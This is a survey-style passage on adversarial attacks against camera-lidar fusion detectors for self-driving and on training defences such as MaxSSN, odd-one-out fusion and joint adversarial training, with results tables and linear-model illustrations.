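The attacks had different aims. The 2022 version raises the whole detection loss, and its gradient passes poorly through voxels. Chandorkar and colleagues used IoU-S, which other researchers designed for lidar detectors. It lowers a confidence score, the square root of the class probability multiplied by the IoU. Chandorkar and colleagues expected its point shifts to be particularly effective against voxels and its added points against pillars. They included both to make the set of attacks fair overall, so the designs can't be ranked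 from any single column of the table.

The 2022 data contain a similar reversal. When Zhang and colleagues used shifts calculated on the segmentation network, PointPillars kept 80% of its mAP, Voxel R-CNN 60% and SECOND 48%, which puts pillars ahead of voxels, as in the 2026 results. PointPillars seems to be very weak against shifts calculated for its own encoding and fairly resistant to others. SECOND may have scored high against the attack calculated on it largely because that attack failed.

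The models also detect objects in different ways. CenterPoint looks for peaks in a map of likely object centres, FocalFormer3D uses a transformer, and SECOND compares the scene with template boxes. Chandorkar and colleagues suggest that their two voxel-based detectors rely too heavily on fine local geometry. CenterPoint's method of finding centres cannot be the whole explanation, because PillarNeSt uses the same output stage and lost much less accuracy when points were shifted. But PillarNeSt also has a different main network, pretrained on images, so the comparison does not isolate the effect of pillars. In the 2026 study, the PointPillars model scored only 35.9 mAP on clean nuScenes data, against 58.0 for CenterPoint, which makes their relative falls in accuracy harder to compare.

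In their roof experiments, Tu and colleagues made the cleanest comparison of encodings by replacing PIXOR's occupied-or-empty voxels with learned pillars and leaving the rest of the network unchanged. The pillar version withstood the roof mesh much better. However, the comparison tested pillars only against a very crude kind of voxel, and only with objects on roofs.

The differences in robustness between designs largely disappear when attacks don't use gradients. In *Hi-ALPS*, Arzberger and Tavakoli Kolagari (2025) perturbed KITTI objects by simple rules, such as moving their outermost points towards the centre. They found no clear link between a detector's type and its robustness. PointRCNN, one of the weakest detectors in the 2022 study, was among the better ones when they perturbed half of each object's points.

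A fair ranking would need an equally strong attack on every design, and a gradient attack that fails at voxel borders does not provide one. The *LiDAR-SHIELD* software (Gkillas, Kapsali and colleagues, 2026) makes such comparisons easier. It applies the same shifting, removal and addition attacks to any lidar detector that can return predictions and gradients, and is set up for SECOND and PointPillars on KITTI. It also includes a black-box attack that avoids the problem at voxel borders because it needs no gradients, but in Chandorkar and colleagues' tests that attack barely affected any detector.

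## Training a fusion detector to withstand the failure of any one sensor

When an attack corrupts the point cloud, the camera image may still show the car clearly, but ordinary training does not guarantee that a fusion detector will use it well. Kim and Ghosh (2019), in *On Single Source Robustness in Deep Fusion Models*, trained the 3D detector AVOD to cope with random noise in either sensor. Yang, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models Against Single-Source Adversaries*, used optimised perturbations, but on a 2D detector. They also added a small network that identifies the perturbed input.

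### Why a detector can come to depend on one sensor

Kim and Ghosh begin with a linear model that can be solved by hand. The quantity to predict, y, depends on three pieces of information. Only the first sensor records z₁, only the second records z₂, and both record z₃. For a camera and a lidar, z₁ might be colour, z₂ depth, and z₃ the general features that mark something as an object:

$$y = \beta_1^\top z_1 + \beta_2^\top z_2 + \beta_3^\top z_3 .$$

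Both sensors supply z₃, so the model can split its weight β₃ between them in any way that satisfies g₁ + g₂ = β₃. Every split gives exactly the right answer on clean data, so performance on clean data doesn't show whether a model takes nearly all of z₃ from the lidar. If it does, noise in the lidar's copy of z₃ enters the prediction with nearly the full weight β₃, while noise in the camera's copy has little effect.

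If independent noise of variance σ² affects every value from sensor 1, the expected squared error is σ²(‖β₁‖² + ‖g₁‖²). The error for sensor 2 has the same form. Changing β₁ or β₂ would harm clean accuracy, so only the split of β₃ is free. Kim and Ghosh choose it by minimising a loss they call MaxSSN, for "maximum single source noise":

$$L_{MaxSSN} = \max_i \; L\big(y,\, f(x_1,\dots,x_i+\epsilon_i,\dots,x_n)\big).$$

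The program corrupts one sensor at a time, computes the loss for each case and keeps the largest. Minimising this maximum makes the model take more of the shared information from the sensor whose own information matters less, until noise in either sensor causes the same error. For example, if ‖β₁‖² = 1, ‖β₂‖² = 2 and ‖β₃‖² = 5, the best split takes 0.6 of the shared information from sensor 1 and 0.4 from sensor 2, and the error is 2.8σ² whichever sensor fails.

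The more obvious approach is to add noise to both sensors at once during training. In the linear model, this always splits the shared information in half, regardless of β₁ and β₂. With the same numbers, the error is 2.25σ² when sensor 1 fails and 3.25σ² when sensor 2 fails, so the worst-case error is higher than under MaxSSN.

### An illustration with unequal budgets

A made-up example with two sensors shows that optimised attacks behave differently from random noise. A detector scores a car as w_I times the image reading plus w_L times the lidar reading, where the weights are non-negative and sum to 1. Both readings are 1 on clean data, so the clean score is always 1. The attacker can lower the image reading by up to 0.2 and the lidar reading by up to 0.6.

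Training against the worst single-sensor attack maximises the smaller of 1 − 0.2w_I and 1 − 0.6w_L. The two are equal when w_I = 0.75 and w_L = 0.25, which gives a worst-case score of 0.85. Training against both attacks at once maximises 1 − 0.2w_I − 0.6w_L. Moving weight from lidar to image always raises this score, so training ends with w_I = 1, w_L = 0 and a score of 0.8.

| Weights (image, lidar) | Image attacked | Lidar attacked | Both attacked |
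|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5, 0.5 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| 0.75, 0.25 (worst single sensor) | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0.70 |
| 1, 0 (both at once) | 0.80 | 1.00 | 0.80 |

Joint training has produced a camera-only detector. That is the right choice if both attacks come together, but it gives up some protection against an attack on the image alone. Ignoring the lidar doesn't reduce clean accuracy in this example, but it would greatly reduce that of a real 3D detector, which would discourage so extreme a solution. Training against random noise would also give a less extreme solution. If the noise had standard deviations of 0.2 for the camera and 0.6 for the lidar, training against both at once would give them weights of 0.9 and 0.1, because the variances of independent errors add.

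In an appendix, Kim and Ghosh analyse optimised attacks on a linear classifier, with the same budget for both sensors. They conclude that training against attacks on both sensors at once can protect against single-sensor attacks just as well as the maximum, provided neither sensor's own information dominates. This slightly overstates the case for joint training, because with equal budgets every split of the shared information gives the same joint loss. Training can produce a balanced split, but the loss does not favour it over a lopsided one. With unequal budgets, the loss favours the sensor that the attacker can change less.

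Yang, Wei and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying and Enhancing Multi-modal Robustness with Modality Preference*, prove a related result for classifiers with two inputs. The attack on one input that a classifier is guaranteed to withstand shrinks as the weight on that input, multiplied by its sensitivity to change, grows. A classifier that relies heavily on a fragile input is therefore easy to fool through that input alone. (This is a different group from the one behind the 2021 defence.)

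### Three training schemes and a new fusion layer

In AVOD, nobody can say which features carry shared information, so Kim and Ghosh cannot set the split directly. They train the whole network instead, alternating clean batches with corrupted ones to preserve clean accuracy. They compare three ways of corrupting a batch:

- **Worst sensor (TrainSSN).** The program makes one copy of the batch with a noisy image and another with a noisy point cloud. It runs the detector on both and updates the weights using only the copy with the higher loss. For two sensors this takes three forward passes and one backward pass.
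- **Alternating (TrainSSNAlt).** The program corrupts the camera in one noisy batch and the lidar in the next, without checking which does more harm. This is cheaper, but it no longer minimises the maximum.
- **Both sensors (TrainASN).** The program corrupts both inputs in every noisy batch. This is the baseline.

They also replace AVOD's averaging step, which can mix the fifth camera channel only with the fifth lidar channel, whether or not the two describe the same thing. The replacement, called a latent ensemble layer, stacks all the channels and learns which to mix:

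$$\hat z_j = \phi\Big(\sum_k w^{(j)}_k z_k\Big).$$

Here z_k is a channel from either sensor, and φ sets negative values to zero. A penalty on the weights pushes many of them towards zero, so each output channel depends on only a few inputs, and some features from a single sensor can pass through unmixed. The weights are the same at every location and stay fixed after training, so the layer has no explicit way to reduce a sensor's weight when that sensor becomes noisy.

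### AVOD with random noise in one sensor

Kim and Ghosh trained on 3,712 KITTI frames and tested on 3,769, for cars only. Their main corruption was Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of about 191 on the 0 to 255 scale for each colour value and 15 centimetres for each lidar coordinate. The image noise is far larger than an adversarial budget, but it is random and was not optimised to make the detector fail.

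The table gives AP at KITTI's moderate difficulty. "One noisy" is the lower of the two scores obtained by corrupting each sensor in turn.

| Fusion layer | Noise in training | 3D: clean | 3D: one noisy | 3D: both noisy | Bird's-eye view: clean | Bird's-eye view: one noisy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Averaging | none | 72.7 | 41.8 | 26.4 | 86.5 | 58.0 |
| Averaging | both sensors | 66.7 | 52.7 | 47.7 | 79.5 | 78.4 |
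| Averaging | worst sensor | 67.1 | 62.1 | 55.4 | 79.6 | 78.9 |
| Averaging | alternating | 67.6 | 57.6 | 56.2 | 86.7 | 79.6 |
| Latent ensemble | none | 67.7 | 54.0 | 41.5 | 85.6 | 72.5 |
| Latent ensemble | both sensors | 64.8 | 58.3 | 63.5 | 78.6 | 78.2 |
| Latent ensemble | worst sensor | 65.0 | 60.4 | 55.7 | 78.8 | 78.2 |
| Latent ensemble | alternating | 66.4 | 55.5 | 53.2 | 79.5 | 76.9 |

Noise in the more damaging sensor lowered ordinary AVOD's 3D AP by 31 points, while noise in the other lowered it by about 8. Worst-sensor training recovered 20 of the 31 points and narrowed the gap between the sensors from 22 points to 3. It beat the both-sensors baseline by more than 9 points, which is consistent with the linear analysis. In bird's-eye view, however, all three schemes scored within about a point of each other, so the choice of scheme mattered mainly for the stricter 3D score.

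The linear model does not predict every result in the table. With the averaging layer, both single-sensor schemes withstood noise in both sensors better than the scheme that trained on noise in both. Kim and Ghosh attribute this to the limits of the averaging layer combined with corrupted feature extraction. With the latent ensemble layer, however, training on noise in both sensors gave the best result when both were noisy.

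The latent ensemble layer raised the "one noisy" 3D score from 41.8 to 54.0 without any noise in training. But once the detector was trained against the worst sensor, plain averaging scored slightly higher than the layer on both clean and noisy data.

Kim and Ghosh describe clean performance as preserved, but one of the paper's reviewers disagreed in comments published by NeurIPS (2019), citing losses of about 5 points in 3D and 7 in bird's-eye view. Those losses appear at moderate difficulty. On easy and hard cars, the clean scores of AVOD with averaging changed by less than half a point after worst-sensor training. KITTI's scoring may explain the difference, because at the time it sampled precision at only 11 levels of recall, so a detector that narrowly missed one level could lose up to about nine points. The true loss on clean data is probably smaller than the drop in the moderate scores,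 and the coarse scoring also makes some of the gaps between training schemes less certain.

Kim and Ghosh also tried a method that takes less computation, freezing the feature extractors of an ordinary AVOD and retraining only the layers that combine features and make predictions. With alternating noise, this offered one of the best trade-offs. The score on clean data fell only from 72.7 to 72.0, while the "one noisy" score rose to 56.2, close to the 57.6 reached by training the whole network with the same scheme. With worst-sensor training, freezing the extractors lowered the "one noisy" score more, from 62.1 to 53.9.

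The result also depended on the fusion layer. Kim and Ghosh also tried stacking the features without the sparse weights and retraining only the later layers. With one noisy sensor, the alternating scheme then reached 37.2, while worst-sensor training reached 55.1, barely better than the 54.5 for both-sensors training.

They repeated the experiment with missing data, using the latent ensemble layer. They kept only 16 of the lidar's 64 beams, or blacked out three of every four rows of the image. Worst-sensor training raised the lower of the two single-sensor scores from 51.7 to 57.9 and lowered the clean-data score by 1.4 points. Both-sensors training raised the lower score to only 53.5 and lowered the clean-data score by almost 6 points.

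In each case the detector was trained and tested on the same type of corruption, so the gains do not show that it would handle an unfamiliar fault. They are even weaker evidence that it would withstand a deliberate attack. In *Sensor Adversarial Traits*, Park, Liu and colleagues (2021) optimised image changes to hide vehicles from AVOD trained with the MaxSSN loss. Their attempts succeeded 87% of the time, compared with 94% against ordinary AVOD.

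### Finding the odd one out among three inputs

Yang and colleagues trained against optimised attacks from the start. Their detector draws 2D boxes on the image and has three inputs: a colour photograph, a depth map made from lidar points, and a second depth map estimated from a pair of cameras. The third input matters because if one input disagrees with the other two, it is probably the faulty one. With only a camera and a lidar, a mismatch shows that something is wrong but not which sensor to trust. They limit their method to three or more inputs.

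Each input has its own feature extractor. A small odd-one-out network takes all three sets of features and outputs four probabilities at each location in the image: that the photograph is perturbed, that the lidar map is, that the stereo map is, or that all are clean. The fusion layer contains four small networks, called experts. Three of them each leave out a different input, and the fourth uses everything. The layer adds up their outputs, weighted by the four probabilities:

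$$z_{out} = \sum_{i=1}^{4} o_i(z)\, e_i(z),$$

where o_i is the probability and e_i the matching expert. If the odd-one-out network gives a probability of 0.95 that the lidar map is perturbed, then 95% of the weight goes to the expert that never receives lidar features. The remaining 5% can still let some of the perturbation through.

Training starts from a detector that already works on clean data, with its feature extractors frozen. For each scene, the program:

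1. runs the clean inputs, for which the right answer from the odd-one-out network is "all clean";
2. attacks each input in turn with PGD, working backwards through the whole detector, including the odd-one-out network;
3. runs the detector on each of the three attacked versions, for which the right answer is the input it has just perturbed;
4. adds up the detection losses and the odd-one-out losses from all four versions, and updates only the odd-one-out network and the fusion layers.

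This method adversarially trains only the fusion step. It adjusts 6.8 million weights and leaves 201 million unchanged, so each update takes less compute, although the attacks still have to pass through the full network. Unlike the MaxSSN loss, which concentrates on the worst input, the objective adds up the losses for all the inputs.

### Results on KITTI in 2D

The attack took ten PGD steps and could change each value in the targeted input by up to 16 on a 256-level scale. For the photograph, that is about eight times the limit Wang and colleagues used for optimised attacks on YOLOv4. For the lidar, the attack changed the finished depth map, after software had spread the measurements into neighbouring pixels and smoothed them. It could therefore alter depths at pixels where no laser pulse had returned.

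These are AP scores for cars at moderate difficulty, with a required IoU of 0.7 in the image:

| Detector | Clean | Photograph attacked | Lidar map attacked | Stereo map attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stacked features, ordinary training | 93.5 | 14.3 | 1.6 | 3.6 |
| Averaging, ordinary training | 93.6 | 12.6 | 3.2 | 3.1 |
| Latent ensemble layer, robust training | 71.4 | 4.0 | 6.8 | 9.4 |
| Gated fusion, robust training | 89.4 | 57.2 | 46.5 | 41.6 |
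| Odd-one-out, robust training | 90.6 | 85.1 | 87.8 | 89.8 |
| Two clean inputs only | – | 90.4 | 93.2 | 92.8 |

The ordinary detectors' AP fell below 15 when any one input was attacked, even though the other two were clean. The odd-one-out detector stayed above 85, within about 3 to 5 points of a detector that never received the attacked input. Results for pedestrians and cyclists were similar, with the odd-one-out detector scoring between 71 and 86 under attack. Its clean score for cars was about 3 points lower than with ordinary training, but the average difference over three splits of the validation data was 1.5 points, smaller than the variation between splits.

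Gated fusion, which also learns to adjust the weight of each input from scene to scene, did much worse after training on single-input attacks. The latent ensemble layer did worse still, but this is weak evidence against Kim and Ghosh's method because Yang and colleagues adapted the layer to a different detector. It lost 22 points on clean data there, which suggests that the adaptation fitted badly.

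The odd-one-out network classified clean scenes correctly 96% of the time and identified the attacked input in 94 to 98% of cases, where guessing would give 25%. Training the fusion layers on attacked data was not enough without the network's accurate output. When Yang and colleagues replaced that output with random guesses, AP for cars fell to 17.9 with the photograph attacked, 1.8 with the lidar map attacked and 1.1 with the stereo map attacked.

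2D detection on KITTI is an easy setting for this defence because each input is nearly sufficient on its own. Single-input detectors scored 92.9 with the photograph, 87.0 with the lidar map and 88.3 with the stereo map, and a detector using all three scored 93.5. The sensors are far less interchangeable in 3D detection. In the nuScenes scores listed by Zhao and colleagues, a camera-only detector trailed a lidar-only one by 23 points, so a 3D detector that correctly rejected its lidar could still miss many objects.

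The three inputs are also not fully independent, because stereo depth is computed from camera images. A sticker on a car or a tampered camera feed could therefore corrupt both the photograph and the stereo map, making the lidar look like the faulty input. Yang and colleagues attacked the stereo map directly, and only one input at a time. An object placed in the scene is a different problem, because all the sensors record it and their data may agree.

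The KITTI comparison omits plain adversarial training, which would also update the feature extractors. Yang and colleagues tried it only on CMU-MOSI, a set of filmed movie reviews in which a model judges the speaker's sentiment from video, audio and text. There it scored 61.2% on clean data, compared with 82.0% for the odd-one-out model. Under attack, it was 0.4 to 3.8 points more accurate than the odd-one-out model. The adversarially trained model did better on attacked reviews than on clean ones, the same suspicious pattern as in the voxel-based lidar detectors. These results are weak evidence about what plain adversarial training would do for a driving detector.

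### Later detectors with a separate path for each sensor

Several newer camera–lidar 3D detectors also keep a path that avoids the faulty sensor, without needing a third input. *Resilient Sensor Fusion under Adverse Sensor Failures via Multi-Modal Expert Fusion* (2025) runs three decoders in parallel, one on camera features, one on lidar features and one on both. *Multi-Modal Decouple and Recouple Network for Robust 3D Object Detection* (2026) separates the features that camera and lidar share from those specific to each sensor. Corruption does not always damage the shared features in both sensors at once, so an intact sensor can partly replace what the other has lost. The network has one expert for a corrupted camera, one for a corrupted lidar and one for when both are corrupted, and it gives more weight to whichever seems more reliable.

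These designs target faults such as a missing camera or dropped lidar beams. Zhao and colleagues note that much of this work trains for a fixed list of corruptions or for the loss of a whole sensor. Such faults are often easy to recognise from one sensor's data alone, as when the camera image is black. An optimised perturbation can leave the image looking normal, and an attacker who knows the detector can also try to mislead the part that estimates sensor reliability. A detector that handles sensor failure well may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks.

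In *Vulnerability-Aware Robust Multimodal Adversarial Training*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2025) instead make the fragile input less sensitive during training. They estimate an input's vulnerability by multiplying the size of its features by the size of the loss gradient with respect to them, which plays the same role as weight times budget in the linear illustration. During adversarial training, they add a penalty on the gradients of all the inputs, to which the most sensitive input contributes most. This improved robustness by 11 to 22% on three multimodal datasets. However, the attacks changed extracted features instead of raw sensor data, and none of the experiments involved a driving detector.

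## Training against pixel and point perturbations: YOLO-based detectors and AVOD

In January 2022, Wang and colleagues published the final version of the broadest comparison of single-sensor and joint adversarial training on camera–lidar detectors. They trained three fusion detectors on optimised changes to pixels, lidar points or both, then attacked each detector through either sensor. Three of the four researchers had earlier attacked fusion models, without trying to defend them, in *Towards Robust Sensor Fusion in Visual Perception* (Wang, Wu and Vorobeychik, 2020).

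### Three fusion detectors and two kinds of attack

The three detectors are AVOD and the early- and late-fusion versions of YOLOv4 from the first section. The researchers also trained a camera-only and a depth-only YOLOv4 for comparison.

| | YOLOv4, early and late fusion | AVOD |
|---|---|---|
| Output | 2D boxes | 3D boxes |
| Lidar input | depth map | bird's-eye-view grid |
| Datasets | Waymo and KITTI | KITTI |
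| Classes on KITTI | all three | cars only |
| Image budget in training | 2 intensity levels | 2 intensity levels |
| Lidar budget in training | 0.3 metres | 0.15 metres |

Wang and colleagues halved the limit on how far lidar points could be moved when attacking AVOD, because its lidar branch was much easier to attack. The reduced limit of 0.15 metres is still more than the width of one of AVOD's grid cells.

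A whole-input attack may change every pixel or lidar point, while a car-box attack may change only those inside the boxes around cars. Each fusion detector had six adversarially trained versions, one for each combination of attack type and choice of sensor (image, lidar or both), besides the ordinary one.

The attacks targeted the box-regression loss, the part of the training loss that measures errors in a box's position and size. Zhang and Wang (2019) had studied such attacks on camera-only 2D detectors in *Towards Adversarially Robust Object Detection*. They found that raising this loss also made classification worse, and that attacking the classification loss also displaced the boxes, because both tasks use the same image features.

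The test sets were small, with 202 frames from Waymo and 118 from KITTI. Wang and colleagues plotted accuracy under attack over a range of budgets. The curves show clearly which detector did better and roughly by how much, but a narrow gap between two curves means little with so few frames.

### Fast training with a single attack step

To keep training affordable, Wang and colleagues used a fast version of FGSM from Wong, Rice and Kolter (2020), in *Fast is better than free*. It adds a random start to the usual single step and cuts back anything over the budget:

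$$\delta_0 \sim \mathrm{Uniform}(-\epsilon,\epsilon), \qquad \delta = \mathrm{Clip}_{[-\epsilon,\epsilon]}\big(\delta_0 + \alpha\,\mathrm{sign}(\nabla_\delta L)\big).$$

The random start matters a great deal. Wong and colleagues trained image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs, and tested them with 50-step PGD. A classifier whose training attacks always started from zero got every attacked image wrong. One trained with random starts got 44% right, close to the 51% for one trained on seven-step PGD.

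Ordinary training of the YOLO detectors took 300 epochs, or passes through the training data. Adversarial training took 25, with a learning rate that rose for the first ten epochs and then fell. Wang and colleagues also tried a longer schedule with a steadily falling learning rate, but it did not make the detectors more robust. They used a similar schedule for AVOD, where adversarial training runs faster.

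### Single-sensor training often failed on its own sensor

Before adversarial training, the fusion detectors usually withstood an attack on one sensor better than the detector that used only that sensor. Early fusion was more robust than late fusion. The 2020 study had found the reverse, but it used the older YOLOv3 and a set of image classifiers, and it attacked the camera with stickers on cars. The ranking of the two designs evidently depends on the set-up. In the later study, early and late fusion performed about equally well after adversarial training.

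Training on image attacks made the camera-only YOLOv4 harder to fool, at least for test attacks with budgets of up to 5 intensity levels. But it often lowered the fusion detectors' accuracy on both clean and attacked images.

Lidar training did better on one test, clearly improving early fusion's resistance to whole-lidar attacks, whether the training attacks had covered the whole point cloud or only the cars. But when the test attack moved only the points on cars, the detector with ordinary training was already quite robust, and every adversarially trained version did worse. Training on whole-lidar attacks lowered accuracy the most. This drop in robustness matters because an attacker is more likely to be able to tamper with a car's surface than to shift every lidar point in the scene.

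These failures are surprising, given what adversarial training minimises. Let θ_adv be the weights it would find if it solved its objective exactly, and θ_ord the weights from ordinary training. On the training data,

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\max_\delta L(\theta_{adv},\delta)\big] \;\le\; \mathbb{E}\big[\max_\delta L(\theta_{ord},\delta)\big],$$

because θ_adv has the lowest average worst-case loss of any weights. If the trained detector nevertheless does worse in testing, then either training came nowhere near the exact solution, or the robustness did not carry over to new scenes, or the lower loss did not translate into a higher mAP.

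Robustness can fail to carry over when training data are scarce. Clarysse, Hörrmann and Yang (2022), in *Why adversarial training can hurt robust accuracy*, prove this for a linear classifier. In their model, one input value carries the true signal, which separates the two classes by a distance r, and all the others are random. The attack can move the signal by up to ε. With fewer training examples than random values, the classifier can also fit the labels using patterns that occur in the random values by chance. After adversarial training, its weights are proportional to

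$$\big[\,r-2\epsilon,\;\; 2\tilde\gamma\,\tilde\theta\,\big],$$

where the first entry is the weight on the signal and the second covers the random values. Here θ̃ is a direction of length 1, and γ̃ measures how well those chance patterns separate the training examples. If r is 12, a training budget of 3 halves the first entry from 12 to 6 and leaves the second unchanged. The attack damages only the true signal, so training shifts the classifier's reliance towards patterns that will not recur in new data. Its error under attack rises steadily with the training budget. Clarysse and colleagues saw a similar effect in real images. When the attack blacked out a small square of a CIFAR-10 photograph, adversarial training raised the error under attack if there were few training images and lowered it if there were many.

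This explanation fits the lidar attacks better than the image attacks. The proof covers attacks that remove information about the class, and moving points by 0.3 metres distorts the shape of a car. Changing colours by 2 levels out of 256 removes almost none of that information, yet whole-image training did the most damage. Nobody has tested the explanation on fusion detectors.

The starting weights may also have affected the results. Wang and colleagues trained their Waymo YOLO detectors from scratch, while Li, Chen and Hu (2023) found in *On the Importance of Backbone to the Adversarial Robustness of Object Detectors* that camera-only 2D detectors gain much more from adversarial training if their feature extractor was already adversarially trained on a large set of labelled photographs. The table shows results for Faster R-CNN, a two-stage image detector, with an image budget of 8 levels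 and AP measured at an IoU threshold of only 0.5.

| Training of Faster R-CNN | Clean AP | AP under three attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.4 | 0.0–0.2 |
| Adversarial, ordinary feature extractor | 58.5 | 19.0–40.3 |
| Adversarial, adversarially pretrained feature extractor | 69.7 | 32.2–51.8 |

The better starting point roughly halved the loss on clean images and raised AP under every attack. The starting point cannot fully explain the fusion results, because the camera-only YOLOv4 became more robust at moderate budgets. No one has published the same experiment for a fusion detector, where the lidar branch would need its own pretrained extractor.

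Image training looked more useful against attacks that did not use the target's weights. Wang and colleagues calculated image perturbations on the camera-only YOLOv4 and applied them to the early-fusion version. These perturbations did clearly less harm when both detectors had received image training than when neither had. Lidar training brought no such improvement, but transferred lidar perturbations did little harm even without it. Both detectors changed between the two tests, so the image result could mean either that the fusion detector had become more robust or that perturbations calculated on the trained camera-only detector transfer less well.

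### Oversized boxes

In one published example, a late-fusion detector trained against whole-image attacks drew a very large box around a car. Wang and colleagues see this as a form of overfitting to the attack used in training. They argue that someone who can alter every pixel is stronger than any realistic attacker, so a detector trained against such attacks becomes too conservative. The large box is safe in that it contains the car, but it no longer shows where the car ends, and a self-driving car that relied on such boxes might stop for vehicles it could easily pass.

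Benchmarks penalise even moderately oversized boxes. If a predicted box contains the whole car but is 20% too wide and 20% too tall, its area is 1.44 times the true box's and the IoU is 1/1.44, or 0.69. At a threshold of 0.7, this counts as both a miss and a false detection. A detector can therefore find every car and still score badly. Such boxes could account for some of the lost accuracy, both on clean data and under attack.

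Boxes far larger than the car suggest that, besides making the detector cautious, training damaged its ability to locate edges. A detector that hedged well would draw boxes of intermediate size. Suppose a perturbation leaves it unable to tell whether a car covers 100 or 144 units of the image, with the smaller box inside the larger. Predicting either box gives an IoU of 0.69 if the other is correct, while a box of 120 units, between the two, gives 0.83 in both cases.

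This adversarial overfitting differs from two problems with similar names. *Overfitting in adversarially robust deep learning* (2020) documents robust overfitting, in which training for too long makes a network less robust. On CIFAR-10, the error on attacked test images was 43.4% when training stopped at the right moment and 50.6% when it ran to the end. Catastrophic overfitting, which Wong and colleagues identified, affects single-step training and leaves a network with no resistance to multi-step attacks. Adversarial overfitting comes from the wrong threat model. Longer or more exact training would not necessarily fix it, because the detector would still be trained against the wrong attack.

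### Why training one sensor can weaken the other

Adversarial training on one sensor's input can also make a two-sensor detector less robust to perturbations of the other's. Wang and colleagues call this a cross-channel externality, after the economists' term for a cost that falls on a third party.

The harm was greatest when detectors trained on perturbed images faced lidar attacks. Whole-image training made the YOLO detectors much worse under both whole-lidar and car-box lidar attacks, and late fusion generally suffered more than early fusion. The harm was smaller but still noticeable when the training perturbations were limited to the car boxes. Lidar training also made the detectors more vulnerable to image attacks in most cases, though the effect was less severe. The exception was late fusion after car-box lidar training, which withstood image attacks as well as before.

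The made-up linear detector from the previous section suggests one way this can happen. Its attacker can lower the image reading by 0.2 or the lidar reading by 0.6. Training against image attacks alone maximises 1 − 0.2w_I, so the image weight w_I falls to 0 and the lidar weight rises to 1. Image attacks then have no effect, but the detector now relies entirely on the sensor it wasn't trained to protect. An attack on the lidar lowers its score to 0.4, compared with 0.7 when the weights were equal.

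If the same thing happened in the YOLO detectors, image training should have made them depend more on the depth map. One way to test this is to compare how much accuracy each detector loses when one sensor is blanked, before and after adversarial training. In the 2020 study, Wang and colleagues blanked each sensor in turn, but only in models with ordinary training. The linear example also predicts that the detector will get better at resisting attacks on the trained sensor, but the fusion detectors often got worse. A shift in reliance can therefore be only part of what happened.

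Some of the apparent harm comes from lower accuracy even without an attack. On Waymo, early fusion had a clean mAP of 0.361 with ordinary training and 0.200 after whole-image training, so its curve under lidar attack starts 0.161 lower. A detector that kept 90% of its clean accuracy under attack would score 0.325 from the higher starting point and 0.180 from the lower one, and would look much less robust in the second case. Accuracy under attack is what matters on the road, but deciding whether training made the lidar branch more fragile would require comparing the share of clean accuracy that each detector keeps.

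### Joint training brought modest gains

One remedy is to perturb both sensors during training, which Li and colleagues' 2026 survey of embodied AI still cites as Wang and colleagues' proposed countermeasure to cross-channel harm. In Wang and colleagues' experiments, this joint training worked clearly better than single-sensor training but did not give strong protection.

On Waymo, joint training made early fusion more robust to whole-image and whole-lidar attacks than ordinary training did, though Wang and colleagues say that the improvement "isn't especially striking". Late fusion also improved against whole-lidar attacks, but it still did worse on attacked images than its ordinarily trained version. Against attacks that moved only the points on cars, every jointly trained version was less robust than the detector with ordinary training.

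The attack used in joint training may have been weaker than intended. An attacker who can change both sensors always has the option of changing only one, so the best joint attack must be at least as damaging as the best image attack:

$$\max_{\delta_I,\,\delta_L} L \;\ge\; \max_{\delta_I,\;\delta_L=0} L .$$

In the 2020 experiments on classifiers, the joint attack succeeded less often than the image attack alone, so the optimiser had failed to find perturbations that were available to it. If the single-step attack had the same trouble with the YOLO detectors, joint training prepared them for attacks weaker than the worst case, which would also help explain why this training did relatively little harm on clean data. The later study does not settle whether this happened. Training with an attack that optimised one sensor at a time and kept the most damaging result would be a useful check.

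Wang and colleagues credit Kim and Ghosh with the idea of joint training, but did not try an adversarial version of the worst-sensor training that had worked better for AVOD's 3D detections under random noise.

### Whole-input and car-box training

The choice of mask mattered in almost every experiment. In image training, car-box perturbations did much less damage than whole-image ones. In lidar training the difference was smaller, though car-box training was somewhat better against car-box attacks. In joint training, car-box perturbations almost always produced the best detectors, even when the test attack covered the whole image or the whole point cloud.

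That last result conflicts with what exact training would give. Exact training on whole-input attacks would minimize the worst-case loss against them on the training data, so training on car-box perturbations, which are a subset of whole-input perturbations, should not protect better against whole-input attacks. That it did suggests a problem with whole-input training itself, either in finding good weights or in carrying robustness over to new frames.

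One plausible cause is that much of the perturbation in a whole-input attack falls on the background. In the 2020 study, Wang and colleagues trained PointNet, the network for raw points, to report whether a car was directly ahead, then attacked it. Moving only the background points worked almost as well as moving all of them. The network had evidently learned to use the surroundings as well as the car, perhaps including the empty space where a car would otherwise be. A detector trained on whole-input attacks must learn to withstand changes to the road, trees and buildings, which may use up capacity it needs for recognising cars.

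A form of the label leaking that may have inflated the scores of the voxel-based lidar detectors could also explain the success of car-box training. A perturbation that stops exactly at the edge of the true box could reveal where that edge is, and a detector could learn to look for the boundary between disturbed and undisturbed pixels. This could raise accuracy under car-box attacks without making the detector more robust. However, it cannot explain the better results under whole-input attacks, where the disturbance has no edge at the box, or the higher accuracy on clean data.

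Earlier work on image classifiers suggested training against attacks that a realistic attacker would use. Wu, Tong and Vorobeychik (2019), in *Defending Against Physically Realizable Attacks on Image Classification*, found that adversarial training with whole-image perturbations gave limited protection against three well-known physical attacks, and that training on images containing a small adversarial rectangle protected much better. Wu and Vorobeychik later worked on the fusion study.

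Car-box perturbations are only a step towards physical realism. No one could paint a car precisely enough to control every pixel to within 2 levels under changing light, or make each lidar return from its surface shift independently. A sticker can change colours by far more than 2 levels, but it covers a limited area. The results show that restricting the perturbation to the target makes better training data, but not that the resulting detectors would withstand a decorated car.

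### The cost in clean accuracy

All the adversarially trained detectors scored lower than their ordinary versions on clean KITTI data. The table gives mAP on a scale from 0 to 1. AVOD's scores are for cars in 3D and are not comparable with the YOLO detectors' scores.

| Detector | Ordinary | Whole image | Image in car boxes | Whole lidar | Lidar in car boxes | Joint, whole input | Joint, car boxes |
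|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| YOLOv4, camera only | 0.441 | 0.346 | 0.380 | – | – | – | – |
| YOLOv4, depth only | 0.323 | – | – | 0.259 | 0.274 | – | – |
| YOLOv4, early fusion | 0.478 | 0.411 | 0.441 | 0.398 | 0.412 | 0.424 | 0.446 |
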